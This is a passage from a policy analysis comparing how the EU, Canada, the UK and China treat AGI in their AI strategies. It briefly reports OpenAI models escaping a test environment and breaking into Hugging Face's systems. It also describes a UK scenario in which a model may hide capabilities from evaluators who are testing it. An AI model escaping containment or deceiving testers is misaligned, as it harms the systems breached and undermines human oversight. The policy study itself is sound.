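Both mentions are in the section on "AI Gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. In the first, the European Commission expects the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap in capabilities "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". It describes AGI as able to handle highly complex and diverse tasks and match human capabilities. In the second, it argues that advancing the frontier, "including towards" AGI, requires helping companies to grow, and then discusses investment funds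 and public procurement. AGI is therefore a goal in this plan, or at least a direction the Commission wants European companies to take. The Commission doesn't discuss AGI as a risk there.

Mentioning AGI helps to justify a large expense. The EU's most powerful existing AI supercomputers have up to 25,000 advanced processors, while a gigafactory would have more than 100,000. The Commission hopes to mobilise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories, or about €4 billion each. A ministry can justify a subsidy for small firms by pointing to the firms it would help, but it needs a more ambitious goal, such as AGI, to justify a €4 billion computer.

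There are signs that the story is ahead of the engineering. The Commission writes that gigafactories will train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters". Take the bottom of that range, 100 trillion, and the 15 trillion training tokens from the earlier example. The usual formula gives:

6 × 100 trillion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10^27 FLOP

That is 900 times the AI Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk. 100,000 processors running at the speed of the H100 chips in the Commission's example would take nearly six years to finish. Newer chips are faster, and a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token needs much less computing, so the figure isn't impossible. But it looks more like an ambition than a specification, and the same is probably true of the references to AGI in that section.

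The plan doesn't mention AGI anywhere else, including in its chapters on adoption, data, skills and regulation. The adoption chapter covers manufacturing, farming, health care and a network of advice centres for small businesses. Its examples include machine vision for a Spanish textile firm and better control of German biogas plants. The words "strong AI" appear outside the gigafactory section only in a reference to the EU's "strong AI talent base", where "strong" describes the talent base.

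Six months later, the Commission published a separate plan for adoption. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that it focuses on using AI across different sectors and adds no new AI legislation. The introduction to the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025) lists "advanced general-purpose AI models" alongside AI agents, digital twins (virtual copies of physical objects or processes) and small specialised models. A factsheet, the European Union's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025), also lists a planned "Frontier AI Initiative" to drive advanced development among measures for getting AI from the laboratory to the market faster, next to advice centres and workforce training. So an adoption plan can include work on the most capable systems. These phrases alone don't show whether the full strategy names AGI.

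### What the searches found

The table puts these results beside those for Germany's strategy and its update.

| Document | Date | Wording found | Treatment of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* | 2018 | "Strong" and "weak" AI | Set aside |
| Germany, update to the strategy | 2020 | No term for AGI; a footnote refers to the 2018 definition | Set aside by reference |
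| European Commission, *AI Continent Action Plan* | April 2025 | "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", twice | Named as a goal |
| European Commission, *Apply AI Strategy* | October 2025 | "Advanced general-purpose AI models" in the introduction; "Frontier AI Initiative" in the factsheet | Not classified |
| Government of Canada, "AI for All" | June 2026 | "Frontier AI companies", "advanced AI systems", "increasingly capable AI" | Replaced |

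Koundouri and colleagues also reported finding nothing on AGI in the African Union's continental strategy, but they did not describe how they searched, so this is weaker evidence than the entries in the table.

### How much adoption explains

Low AI adoption doesn't by itself explain why a government's plan leaves out AGI. Canada and the EU had nearly the same share of businesses using AI, and both wanted to raise it quickly, but only the European Commission's plan named AGI.

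A narrower explanation, that drafters mention AGI where it is useful for the measure they are describing, fits better. The European plan is a fairly good test because one institution published the whole document at the same time. The Commission gave a one-line definition of AGI in the gigafactory section but left the term out of the adoption chapter. If it had done so because AGI seemed too distant or too hard to define, it should have left AGI out of the gigafactory section as well. The simplest explanation is that AGI helped the case for giant computers but not the case for advising textile firms. Different teams may have written the two parts, but that would be much the same explanation, since teams with different tasks would have found different uses for the term.

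Canada's computing plans also fit this explanation. The government wants a world-leading public supercomputer by 2031, and partnerships under negotiation would provide data centres with 850 megawatts of capacity by 2030. A drafter could easily have mentioned AGI here, as the Commission did. But the government's reasons for these projects don't require AGI. It justifies the supercomputer as a secure resource for researchers and small firms, and the data centres as a way to depend less on foreign providers.

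The lack of a frontier developer is a weaker explanation for leaving AGI out. The Canadian government describes the country as home to "one of only a handful of frontier model companies in the world", meaning Cohere. That may be generous, since the main strength it attributes to Cohere is handling sensitive data securely, which is valuable to a bank but isn't what makes a model one of the most capable. Even so, the government can't have left AGI out because it believed Canada had no frontier company. In the European plan, the Commission admits that the EU is behind the United States and China in data centre capacity, and it uses AGI as a reason to catch up. Being behind can evidently make a government more likely to name AGI.

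Trust may matter more in Canada's case. The Government of Canada reports that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity and that the country ranks 42nd of 47 on trust in AI. It calls low trust and low literacy the "binding constraints" on adoption. It wants its projects in health care and other fields to show people that AI is useful and "not an abstraction or threat". A paragraph on machines that could match people at most work would be awkward in such a document, whether the government presented them as a danger or an ambition. Officials might therefore have left AGI out deliberately, but the published text is also compatible with their never having had a reason to think of it.

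Governments may also divide the subject between documents, as Faveri and Bhasin suggest they do with national security. The Commission could leave the dangers of advanced models out of its action plan because the AI Act already deals with many of them, and the plan's chapter on regulation is about helping companies to comply. Canada's commitment on frontier companies refers to national security, so the details may be in unpublished government papers. If so, the omission is weak evidence of how seriously officials take AGI.

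Canada's records could help to distinguish these possibilities. While preparing the strategy, the government received more than 11,000 submissions, some from people concerned about AI safety, and took advice from a task force of 28 experts. If many of them raised AGI and an early draft discussed it, somebody took it out, but if hardly anyone raised it, the drafters were probably just writing about adoption.

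## The United Kingdom: from AGI as a long-term risk to frontier AI

The British government named AGI in its national AI strategy nearly five years before Canada published a plan that avoided the term. In the *National AI Strategy* (2021), ministers wrote that they took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, where "non-aligned" means pursuing goals that people don't want it to pursue. In 2023, government scientists advised against concentrating on AGI, and the government has since built its testing programme around "frontier AI". But ministers still use the term AGI when Parliament asks them about it, and in 2026 one spoke of superintelligence as if it had nearly arrived.

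### The strategy of 2021

The strategy is a ten-year plan with three parts: investment in research and skills, the spread of AI through the economy, and governance. Most of it could appear in a plan for AI adoption, but two passages deal with AGI.

The first is in the introduction, under the heading "The longer term". The strategy notes that researchers have been promising breakthroughs in "about 20 years" since the 1950s and that AGI "may seem like a science fiction concept", but adds that concern about AI safety is not confined to the fringes of the field. It keeps the government's first focus on existing systems, while committing it to watching the technology, taking the possibility of AGI seriously and steering AI in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". It also says that AI could change society as much as the car or the internet did, long before any system "wakes up". The phrase "wakes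 up" confuses AGI with strong AI in Searle's sense.

The American council had cited the same poor record of predictions in 2016, but then made its own forecast. The British strategy gave no date for AGI, so its case for paying attention to AGI doesn't depend on a forecast.

The second passage comes at the end of the governance section, just before the strategy's closing page on next steps. It opens with the sentence about non-aligned AGI, immediately followed by deepfakes, misinformation and attacks on infrastructure. Under the strategy, the Office for AI, the team responsible for AI policy, was to coordinate across government an assessment of long-term risks. The government also promised to monitor progress in AI more precisely and to treat "narrow and more general AI as a top-level security issue".

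None of the resulting actions mentions AGI. The part on governance ends with ten actions, of which the last two are relevant: to assess "long term AI safety and risks", and to work with defence, national security and leading researchers on anticipating and preventing catastrophic risks. The summary at the front of the strategy lists 39 actions, and two are relevant. One is to set up "horizon scanning functions" within six months to make the government more aware of AI safety. The other is the work on catastrophic risks, although in the summary its purpose is also to "safely advance AI". Officials could have completed all 39 actions without discussing AGI again, and the term does not appear in the summary.

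### Where the passage came from and what followed

The government credits the AI Council, a group of outside experts that it set up in 2019, with a central role in gathering evidence for the strategy. In January 2021, the council published a roadmap with 16 recommendations, and its main request was for a national strategy. A month later, ministers wrote in the *Government Response to the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that they were considering the idea. This history does not explain why the strategy discusses AGI.

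The links beside the first passage are a better clue. One leads to a 2016 article in *MIT Technology Review* titled "Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence", and another to an AI page from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Somebody involved in the drafting evidently knew the arguments about existential risk and wanted to show that respectable people made them. The links don't show who proposed the passage or whether anyone opposed it.

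It is also hard to tell what the strategy achieved. The horizon scanning was due by about March 2022. The clearest example of the promised monitoring is the work of the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, which was set up in November 2023. Its purpose, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. But the institute began work some 20 months after the deadline and a year after the release of ChatGPT, so it might well have been set up even if the strategy had never mentioned AGI.

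Coordination across government is more doubtful. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked how the government was coordinating its preparations for a loss of control over AI. The Office for AI was supposed to arrange something close to this in 2021. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, replied that "many experts" took the possibility seriously, and then turned to the AI Security Institute's research (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a copy of the official record). That research is useful, but it isn't a plan for what the energy, health and defence ministries should do.

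### Why government scientists set AGI aside

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, a discussion paper from October 2023, gives the fullest British explanation for not concentrating on AGI. The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for it between April and September that year. The paper is labelled "Not a statement of government policy", so its reasoning is that of the scientists and not necessarily of ministers. However, it uses what it calls the government's chosen definition of frontier AI, which is close to the usual one.

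The scientists devote ten paragraphs to AGI. The experts they consulted gave arrival dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said it would never arrive. Several people at leading AI companies thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. The scientists point out that many of those who expect AGI soon have a commercial interest in the technology, and that independent experts generally can't inspect the models. They also expect people to disagree about whether any particular system is an AGI.

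The scientists' stated reason for not focusing on AGI is separate from these difficulties. They argue that a model's risks come from its capabilities and how people use it, "not the breadth of tasks" at which it can match humans. A future model that was far better than people at some things and worse at others probably wouldn't count as AGI, but it could still be dangerous. The scientists conclude that a focus on AGI "may not be productive", and organise the paper around capabilities and risks.

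This reasoning works well for misuse and accidents. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's engineers faced the same problem whether or not those models were AGI.

But the argument shows only that a system can be dangerous without being an AGI, not that breadth is harmless. The scientists themselves write that more general systems will be harder to test against every possible use before release. If an inspector needs a week to test a model for each use, a model with five uses takes five weeks, and one with 500 takes almost ten years. Breadth also matters for employment. An accountant who loses work to a narrow accounting system can train for another office job, but retraining is little help if a more general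 system can do most office jobs.

The scientists didn't ignore the road to AGI, either. They list six things that more general systems would need:

- better memory
- better planning and reasoning
- greater accuracy
- more autonomy
- a better understanding of the physical world
- some ability to improve themselves after release

According to the paper, most definitions of AGI would require these abilities, and measuring them could help officials notice worrying developments. It would also let a government track progress towards AGI without having to announce its arrival, which avoids much of the difficulty over definitions.

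The scientists write that future systems will need these abilities to "fully meet the definition of Frontier AI", but the best models of 2023 already met the government's own definition. This inconsistency suggests that the drafters sometimes had something closer to AGI in mind when they wrote "frontier AI".

### AGI in the scenarios for 2030

The paper ends its discussion of uncertainty with five scenarios, one of which includes AGI. It describes them as plausible futures, not predictions. It leaves out mostly pleasant scenarios because the purpose was to test policies.

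| Scenario | Most capable AI in 2030 | Does anyone claim AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source agents that plan and act on their own | No |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Fairly narrow systems that automate work in some sectors | No |
| AI "Wild West" | Many moderately capable systems from many developers | No |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A system that can apparently do almost any cognitive task | Yes, its developer |
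| AI disappoints | Somewhat better versions of the tools of 2023 | No |

In the "knife edge" scenario, a large company launches a service "badged as AGI", and the evidence seems to support it despite some scepticism. The wording lets the writers explore the consequences without ruling on whether the system qualifies. It passes all the agreed safety checks. Even so, the evaluators can't tell whether it is hiding something because it recognises that they are testing it, and some researchers fear that it could improve its own code until it became a superintelligence. (OpenAI's own claim about AGI, in September 2026, came about three years ahead of this scenario.)

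A comparison with the first scenario supports the scientists' argument. By 2030, the world in that scenario is in some ways more dangerous than the one with AGI, although nobody in it claims to have built AGI. AI-based attacks on infrastructure are frequent there, and terrorist groups are trying to develop biological weapons. In the AGI scenario, the economy is growing and most people are happy to use the technology.

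The policy questions differ, however. In the first scenario, the question is how to hold open-source developers to account across borders. In the AGI scenario, the questions are how to prevent an existential catastrophe once society depends on such a system, and what governments should do when private companies hold so much power. Leaving AGI out of the exercise would probably have left out those questions too.

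### Growth in one document, loss of control in another

The Labour government elected in 2024 published its AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, presented it to the House of Commons as a way to grow the economy and rebuild public services, according to the copy of his statement in John Whittingdale's *Artificial Intelligence Opportunities Action Plan*. The Athens researchers reported that the plan doesn't address AGI. A year later, the prime minister's foreword to the government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), had much the same emphasis on productivity, skills and public services.

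Labour's election manifesto had promised action on the most powerful models. In published evidence to Parliament's human rights committee, a witness said that ministers described the scope of their planned AI bill as "tomorrow's models, not today's". The witness also complained that the Action Plan contained little on reducing risks. On this evidence, ministers meant the plan to cover adoption and the bill to cover future systems. That would have been reasonable if they had introduced the bill, but they did not.

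The work on dangerous capabilities went to the institute, which Kyle renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", but he also said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand "how AI could undermine human control". His department, DSIT, said in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the institute's work would not change. Loss of human control is people's main fear about non-aligned AGI, so the concern of 2021 remained after the name change.

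That August, the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) introduced another term, "transformative AI". It gives Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, the additional job of preparing the country for such AI. The announcement doesn't define the term, but forecasters use it for something at least as ambitious as AGI.

The institute's own reporting follows the approach of the 2023 paper. It measures what models can do in particular fields and sets no threshold for AGI in its headline findings, which DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarised in December 2025:

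- Models succeeded at about 50% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 9% in 2023.
- They completed hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, compared with under 5% two years earlier.
- The length of some cyber tasks that they could do unaided was doubling roughly every eight months.

A minister can learn a good deal from such figures about when a model might help an attacker. The figures are less useful to a labour ministry, because they cover only a few technical fields and don't show how much of the country's other work AI could do.

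### What ministers tell Parliament

AGI is easier to find in ministers' answers than in their plans. On 3 December 2025, Narayan wrote that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around AGI and artificial superintelligence, but that the possibility of their development "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Two weeks later, Baroness Lloyd repeated the sentence word for word in an answer to the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, 2025). She had been asked only about superintelligent AI, so the government brought up AGI itself.

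The repetition shows that this was an agreed line rather than one minister's opinion. The wording is close to that of 2021, despite a change of governing party, but it omits the phrase "long term".

Ministers don't choose the questions they receive, which may explain why their answers differ from the plans. Someone drafting a document about growth can leave out AGI if it seems awkward, but a minister asked about superintelligence can't easily change the subject. This fits the pattern in the European Commission's action plan, which mentions AGI only where it helps the argument.

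The government went a little further in spoken answers. In February 2026, Baroness Berger asked when it expected superintelligence. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security, but he did not adopt that date as the government's own (Hansard, 2026). Another peer answered that most experts expected AGI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and urged ministers to concentrate on global competition (Westminster Brief). The Forecasting Research Institute's experts would have put it later still, and the dates politicians quote seem to depend on which experts they have read.

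The government's main policy on regulation fits AGI less well than these answers suggest. Narayan told Parliament in February 2026 that Britain wanted to regulate the "vast majority" of AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). A medical regulator would check AI in hospitals, and a financial regulator would check AI in banks. This suits a narrow system with one purpose, but an AGI would have no point of use while its developer was still testing it and thousands once it was on sale. The phrase "vast majority" allows exceptions, most obviously for the most advanced models, but without the promised bill the government had to rely mainly on the institute's tests.

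### Superintelligence in 2026

Members of Parliament became more insistent after the Hugging Face attack. In early September, Alex Sobel, a Labour member, introduced a bill drafted by the campaign group ControlAI to prohibit artificial superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill* defines superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise, circumvent or subvert bodies such as the armed forces, the government or the intelligence services.

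This definition takes the reasoning of 2023 to its conclusion, because it depends only on dangerous capability and not on any comparison with people. A narrow program that could shut down the army's communications might therefore be a "superintelligence" in law, but a system that surpassed every doctor and mathematician would not be if it posed no threat to the state. The definition would also be hard to apply, because a regulator would need to show that a system could defeat the authorities before it had done so. The bill partly deals with this by also restricting "precursors", the resources that go into building such a system.

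Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government would not support the ban but was considering narrower measures on national security. The government's AI update of 7 September listed no frontier AI bill of its own. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* predicted that this one would make little progress.

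The same month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill. Its inquiry covered the effects of AI on human rights in general, but its chair, Alton (2025), wrote in *Joint Committee on Human Rights inquiry into artificial intelligence and human rights* that during the hearings he had quoted warnings by Stephen Hawking and Geoffrey Hinton about existential threats. The committee can't commit the government to a policy, so its report is evidence only of pressure on ministers.

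By October, ministers' language had changed. Narayan, whose post now included attending Cabinet, said that the world was crossing the threshold into "the age of superintelligence" and that developers must build machines "that leave us human beings in charge" (LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*). Taken literally, this claim is far bolder than anything in the 2021 strategy, which described AGI as a possibility that might sound like science fiction. But he was speaking about cyber defence, and the measures he announced, which concerned testing models and protecting services such as hospitals, would make sense even if superintelligence were decades away.

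Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, gave more detail on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, where senior members of Parliament question the prime minister. He read from a letter in which the AI Security Institute warned, while admitting great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. The institute also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The institute was particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement.

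The official account, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, refers to "frontier AI" and to systems that "could build themselves without human control", but does not use the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". Burnham wants the G20 countries to accept four principles in 2027. The first is that "AI does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. This describes alignment in plain words, a concern that the 2021 strategy had linked to AGI.

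This time the government backed its concern with more money and authority. It had added £500 million in its budget for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, although the release doesn't specify the share for testing. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. A House of Lords committee had asked for one before the 2021 strategy, and ministers had replied in February 2021 that they would consider it as part of the strategy.

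## China, South Korea and Russia: AGI as a goal of development

Officials in China, South Korea and Russia have mostly written about AGI as something to build, whereas British ministers have mostly treated it as a danger to prepare for. Naming AGI as a goal does not necessarily show a firmer commitment, because a government can do so without funding it. In 2023, Beijing's city government backed its goal with plans for subsidised computing power. China's national five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 mentions AGI in only twelve Chinese characters and allocates no money to it.

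The Chinese documents are also ambiguous because *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能) can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. *Rengong zhineng* is artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means general or suitable for common use. Depending on the translation, the same sentence can read as a commitment to develop machines that match people at most mental work or merely better versions of today's chatbots. Leaving *tongyong* untranslated, as in "*tongyong* AI", preserves both meanings.

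### China's national plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, released its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), China was to keep pace with the world's most advanced countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan does not set AGI as a goal for any of these years. The closest it comes is a hope for breakthroughs by 2025 in AI with "autonomous learning ability", which many narrow systems have.

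The term does appear elsewhere in the plan. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, quotes a line about mathematical models and theory for data-driven *tongyong* AI, which was therefore a research topic in 2017, though a small one. Some commentators have overlooked this line. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) describes the new five-year plan as the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. The Jamestown Foundation also later writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term, despite having quoted the line. Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* is more careful, saying that the 2017 plan and its successors "rarely mention general systems".

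The next national mention came in late April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. The Politburo, a group of 24 officials near the top of the Communist Party, published a summary of its quarterly meeting on the economy. In Heide's translation, the summary says that "importance should be attached to the development of general artificial intelligence", and calls for an environment that supports innovation and for attention to preventing risks. The Chinese sentence uses the same verb, *zhongshi* (attach importance to), for both development and risk prevention. South China Morning Post's *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* reported this as the leadership going public with its concerns about AGI, but it would have been equally fair to report enthusiasm.

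In August 2025, the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan for spreading AI through science, industry, consumption and government, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The Jamestown Foundation argues that the plan made applied AGI a benchmark of national modernisation. The passages it quotes cover foundation models for science, AI agents and companies built around AI, but none contains the term *tongyong* AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), from the newsletter AI Safety in China, reports that the term did not appear in any major national policy document between the Politburo's mention in 2023 and the five-year plan of March 2026. If that is right, the AI Plus plan doesn't use the term, and the Jamestown Foundation's claim depends on counting agents and large models as a form of AGI.

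China's government submitted the five-year plan to the legislature on 5 March 2026. Chapter 12, on computing power, algorithms and data, contains the sentence that mentions AGI. In the Chinese text of NPC Observer's *15th Five Year Plan Draft* (2026), that sentence encourages innovation in agents, robots, groups of cooperating machines and AI that handles several kinds of data. It then calls, in twelve characters, for exploring the development paths of *tongyong* AI. The legislature passed the plan on 12 March, and it was public by the next day, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). A post on the forum LessWrong, *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, quotes the same sentence from a government website's copy of the adopted plan. According to the post, AGI gets less than half a sentence in the 140-page document.

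The planners attached no deadline, budget or responsible ministry to the phrase. In the previous section of the same chapter, they discuss supercomputers, including whether to build "ultra-large" clusters for AI, but don't mention *tongyong* AI. By contrast, the European Commission used AGI in its action plan as part of the case for buying giant computers. The Chinese planners also leave the term out of their box on AI Plus, which covers six areas from scientific research to global cooperation.

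China's premier also delivers an annual work report on the government's priorities for the coming year. Johanna Costigan, an independent writer, notes in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) that the 2026 report leaves AGI out. She infers that officials consider AGI worth including in a five-year plan but not urgent enough for a one-year plan. This inference is reasonable. It resembles the argument that strategies omit AGI because it is too far off, except that here the longer plan gave drafters room to include it.

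### Beijing's 21 measures

Beijing's city government went much further than the national planners. On 23 May 2023, about a month after the Politburo meeting, it issued 21 measures to promote *tongyong* AI, according to China Justice Observer's *Beijing Promotes Artificial Intelligence Development*. Three deal with computing power, three with data, five with models and the technology behind them, six with applications and four with supervision.

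Computing power was the first priority because local companies were short of it. Heide notes that officials called the need "urgent" and that American export controls had probably made the shortage worse. The city wanted a "compute partnership" between Alibaba's cloud business and a Beijing supercomputing centre to pool and subsidise computing for teams building large models. It also planned to use machines in nearby Tianjin and Hebei. A similar "data partnership" began with nine members.

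The research measures sound most like a plan for AGI. In the English version (Beijing Municipal Government, 2023), the city commits to research on basic theory for AGI and on new ways of reaching it, including general intelligent agents, embodied intelligence (AI with a body, such as a robot) and brain-inspired intelligence. Officials were evidently unsure that larger language models would be enough, since they wanted research on alternatives while also paying for the models.

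Heide reports that the city also wanted some safeguards, with independent non-profit bodies developing tests for models and a security assessment required for models able to influence public opinion on a large scale. He also found support for research on "intent alignment", but the word "alignment" does not appear in the city's English version. Foreign readers relying on that version would find the security assessments and the protection of personal data but miss the measure most relevant to losing control of an AGI.

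Jin (2023) reports in *Beijing, Shanghai, and Shenzhen Bring Out Policies to Support AI Sector* that the city also set a financial target in a companion plan. Beijing wanted its core AI industry to grow by 10% a year and reach 300 billion yuan (about $42 billion) by 2025. That is three-quarters of the State Council's 2017 goal for the whole country's core AI industry by the same year. But the target covers sales of every kind of AI, including face recognition sold to shops.

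### What the Chinese term promises

The title of the Beijing measures has had at least three English translations. The city government used "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)". *Beijing to establish AI innovation hub by 2025* (2023), in the state newspaper China Daily, called the subject "general AI". CSET's translation of the *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024) used "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" for the same measures. An English search for "AGI" would find only the city government's version.

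One way to choose between the meanings is to try each of them in the sentence. The wording below is condensed from the translations.

| Text | With "general-purpose AI" | With "human-level AI" |
|---|---|---|
| National plan, 2017: models and theory for data-driven *tongyong* AI | Makes sense | Makes sense |
| Politburo, 2023: attach importance to developing *tongyong* AI | Makes sense | Makes sense |
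| Beijing, 2023: apply *tongyong* AI in finance and health care | Makes sense | Hardly possible in 2023 |
| Beijing, 2023: find new paths to *tongyong* AI | Possible | More natural |
| Five-year plan, 2026: explore the development paths of *tongyong* AI | Possible | More natural |

The Beijing measures make sense only if the term has both meanings. Six of them concern practical uses, including customer support at banks and answering the public's questions about government services. The term must mean large models there, because no human-level AI was available in 2023. In the research measures, which call for new theory and new approaches, it makes more sense as AGI. The drafters may not have noticed a difference, because the same Chinese term covers both.

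The five-year plan offers a better clue. The sentence after the one about *tongyong* AI calls for *tongyong* and industry-specific large models to develop side by side, and for companies to put them to use. There the word clearly means "general-purpose", because it contrasts with models built for one industry. It could mean the same in the earlier sentence, but I think AGI is the likelier meaning there, though not by a wide margin. That sentence talks about "exploring" paths to *tongyong* AI, which would be an odd way to describe general-purpose models when China already has many of them and the next sentence calls for companies to use them.

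Official translators agree with that reading. *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, translates the phrase as "explore development paths of artificial general intelligence". Costigan prefers "general-purpose AI" because, in her view, the Chinese term describes how widely people can use a tool, while American definitions of AGI usually stress resemblance to human intelligence. The *Economic Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper that Heide cites, explained the Politburo's term as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". This definition falls somewhere between the two readings. It includes autonomy and creativity, which the EU's AI Act doesn't require of a general-purpose model, but it doesn't compare the system with people.

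The translation matters most to foreign governments. If the Politburo meant general-purpose AI in 2023, it was telling officials to support the industry that had just produced ChatGPT and to watch for its side effects. If it meant AGI, it was endorsing the declared aim of OpenAI and DeepMind. An American official who read only the AGI translation could reasonably have recommended a faster American programme, even if the Politburo meant only systems like ChatGPT.

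### Is China racing to build AGI?

The Jamestown Foundation makes the fullest case that AGI is a top priority for the Chinese state. Its best evidence is the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which opened in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, with the backing of the city and two national ministries. Its director is Song-Chun Zhu, a computer vision researcher who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. The institute's task is to build "general intelligent agents" with the core cognitive abilities of humans, which is a larger goal than better office software however the Chinese is translated.

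The Jamestown Foundation also lists local programmes. Anhui province has a three-year action plan for *tongyong* AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai named five fields of research under the same term, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. Anhui's plan is weaker evidence of an AGI goal than it looks. It came with a competition for applications of *tongyong* AI that attracted more than 300 teams, some of which could win large subsidies. These teams can't have been applying AGI, so they must have been competing with products built on existing models.

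The national evidence has the same weakness. In June 2025, China's industry ministry told officials to coordinate work on *tongyong* large models and industry-specific ones. The Jamestown Foundation concludes that AGI had become a basic part of industrial strategy, but *tongyong* here means "general-purpose", as it does in the five-year plan. President Xi Jinping's speeches are also inconclusive. In 2018 he urged scientists to explore uncharted areas of AI, but the Jamestown Foundation concedes that he did not use the term AGI. When he next led a Politburo study session on AI, in April 2025, he called for better Chinese chips and software and for using AI to speed up science, according to the summary in CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

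The Jamestown Foundation holds that the Chinese state pursues advanced research and widespread deployment together because each helps the other. That may well be true, but it means that spending on either factory software or a brain-inspired robot counts as evidence that the state is pursuing AGI, and it is hard to think of any AI spending that would count against that claim.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". They report that most of the country's influential policy advisers think today's AI is a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They add that the leadership has not made AGI a national priority or target, and that there is no sign of a huge state project to build it. Officials want AI to make the economy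 more productive and less dependent on cheap exports, and they expect to achieve this by persuading firms to use the technology.

The article also offers an explanation for why so many Americans believe in the race. Companies such as OpenAI have used it to argue for more energy infrastructure, fewer state regulations and access to copyrighted data. That the belief is convenient for these companies is a reason to check it, but not to think it false. The article's main weakness is that it doesn't name the sceptical advisers. The lack of visible investment could also mean that the investment is secret, though a project that needed hundreds of thousands of chips would be difficult to hide.

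The five-year plan appeared after both articles, so it is a fair test of them. It mentions AGI, which a government that cared only about adoption would have had no need to do. But it uses "explore", about the weakest verb available, where a government in a race would probably have set a date, a level of ability or a budget. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to the DigiChina forum, counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. AI Safety in China counts 30, presumably by a different rule. AGI accounts for about 2% of the mentions by the first count and 3% by the second.

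Most other readers of the plan also emphasise deployment. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, describes the planners' aims as self-reliance and diffusion (getting AI into general use). The trade newspaper China Electronics News (2026) wrote in August that the core of AI Plus is to let applications lead. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the forum, sees AI as the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation and mentions AGI only as the last item in a list of technologies the plan promotes.

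On this evidence, the Chinese government puts adoption first and treats AGI as a research possibility that it doesn't want to miss. Some company leaders are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has publicly said he wants to create AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. The Jamestown Foundation cites the Alibaba remark as a sign of what the state now believes, but it is direct evidence only of what the chief executive tells the public. Chinese firms could easily be racing to build AGI even if the government isn't. Government support for chips, data centres and large models would help those firms either way, so the plan's modest wording offers little reassurance to rivals who worry about what Chinese laboratories might build.

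### South Korea's "AGI era"

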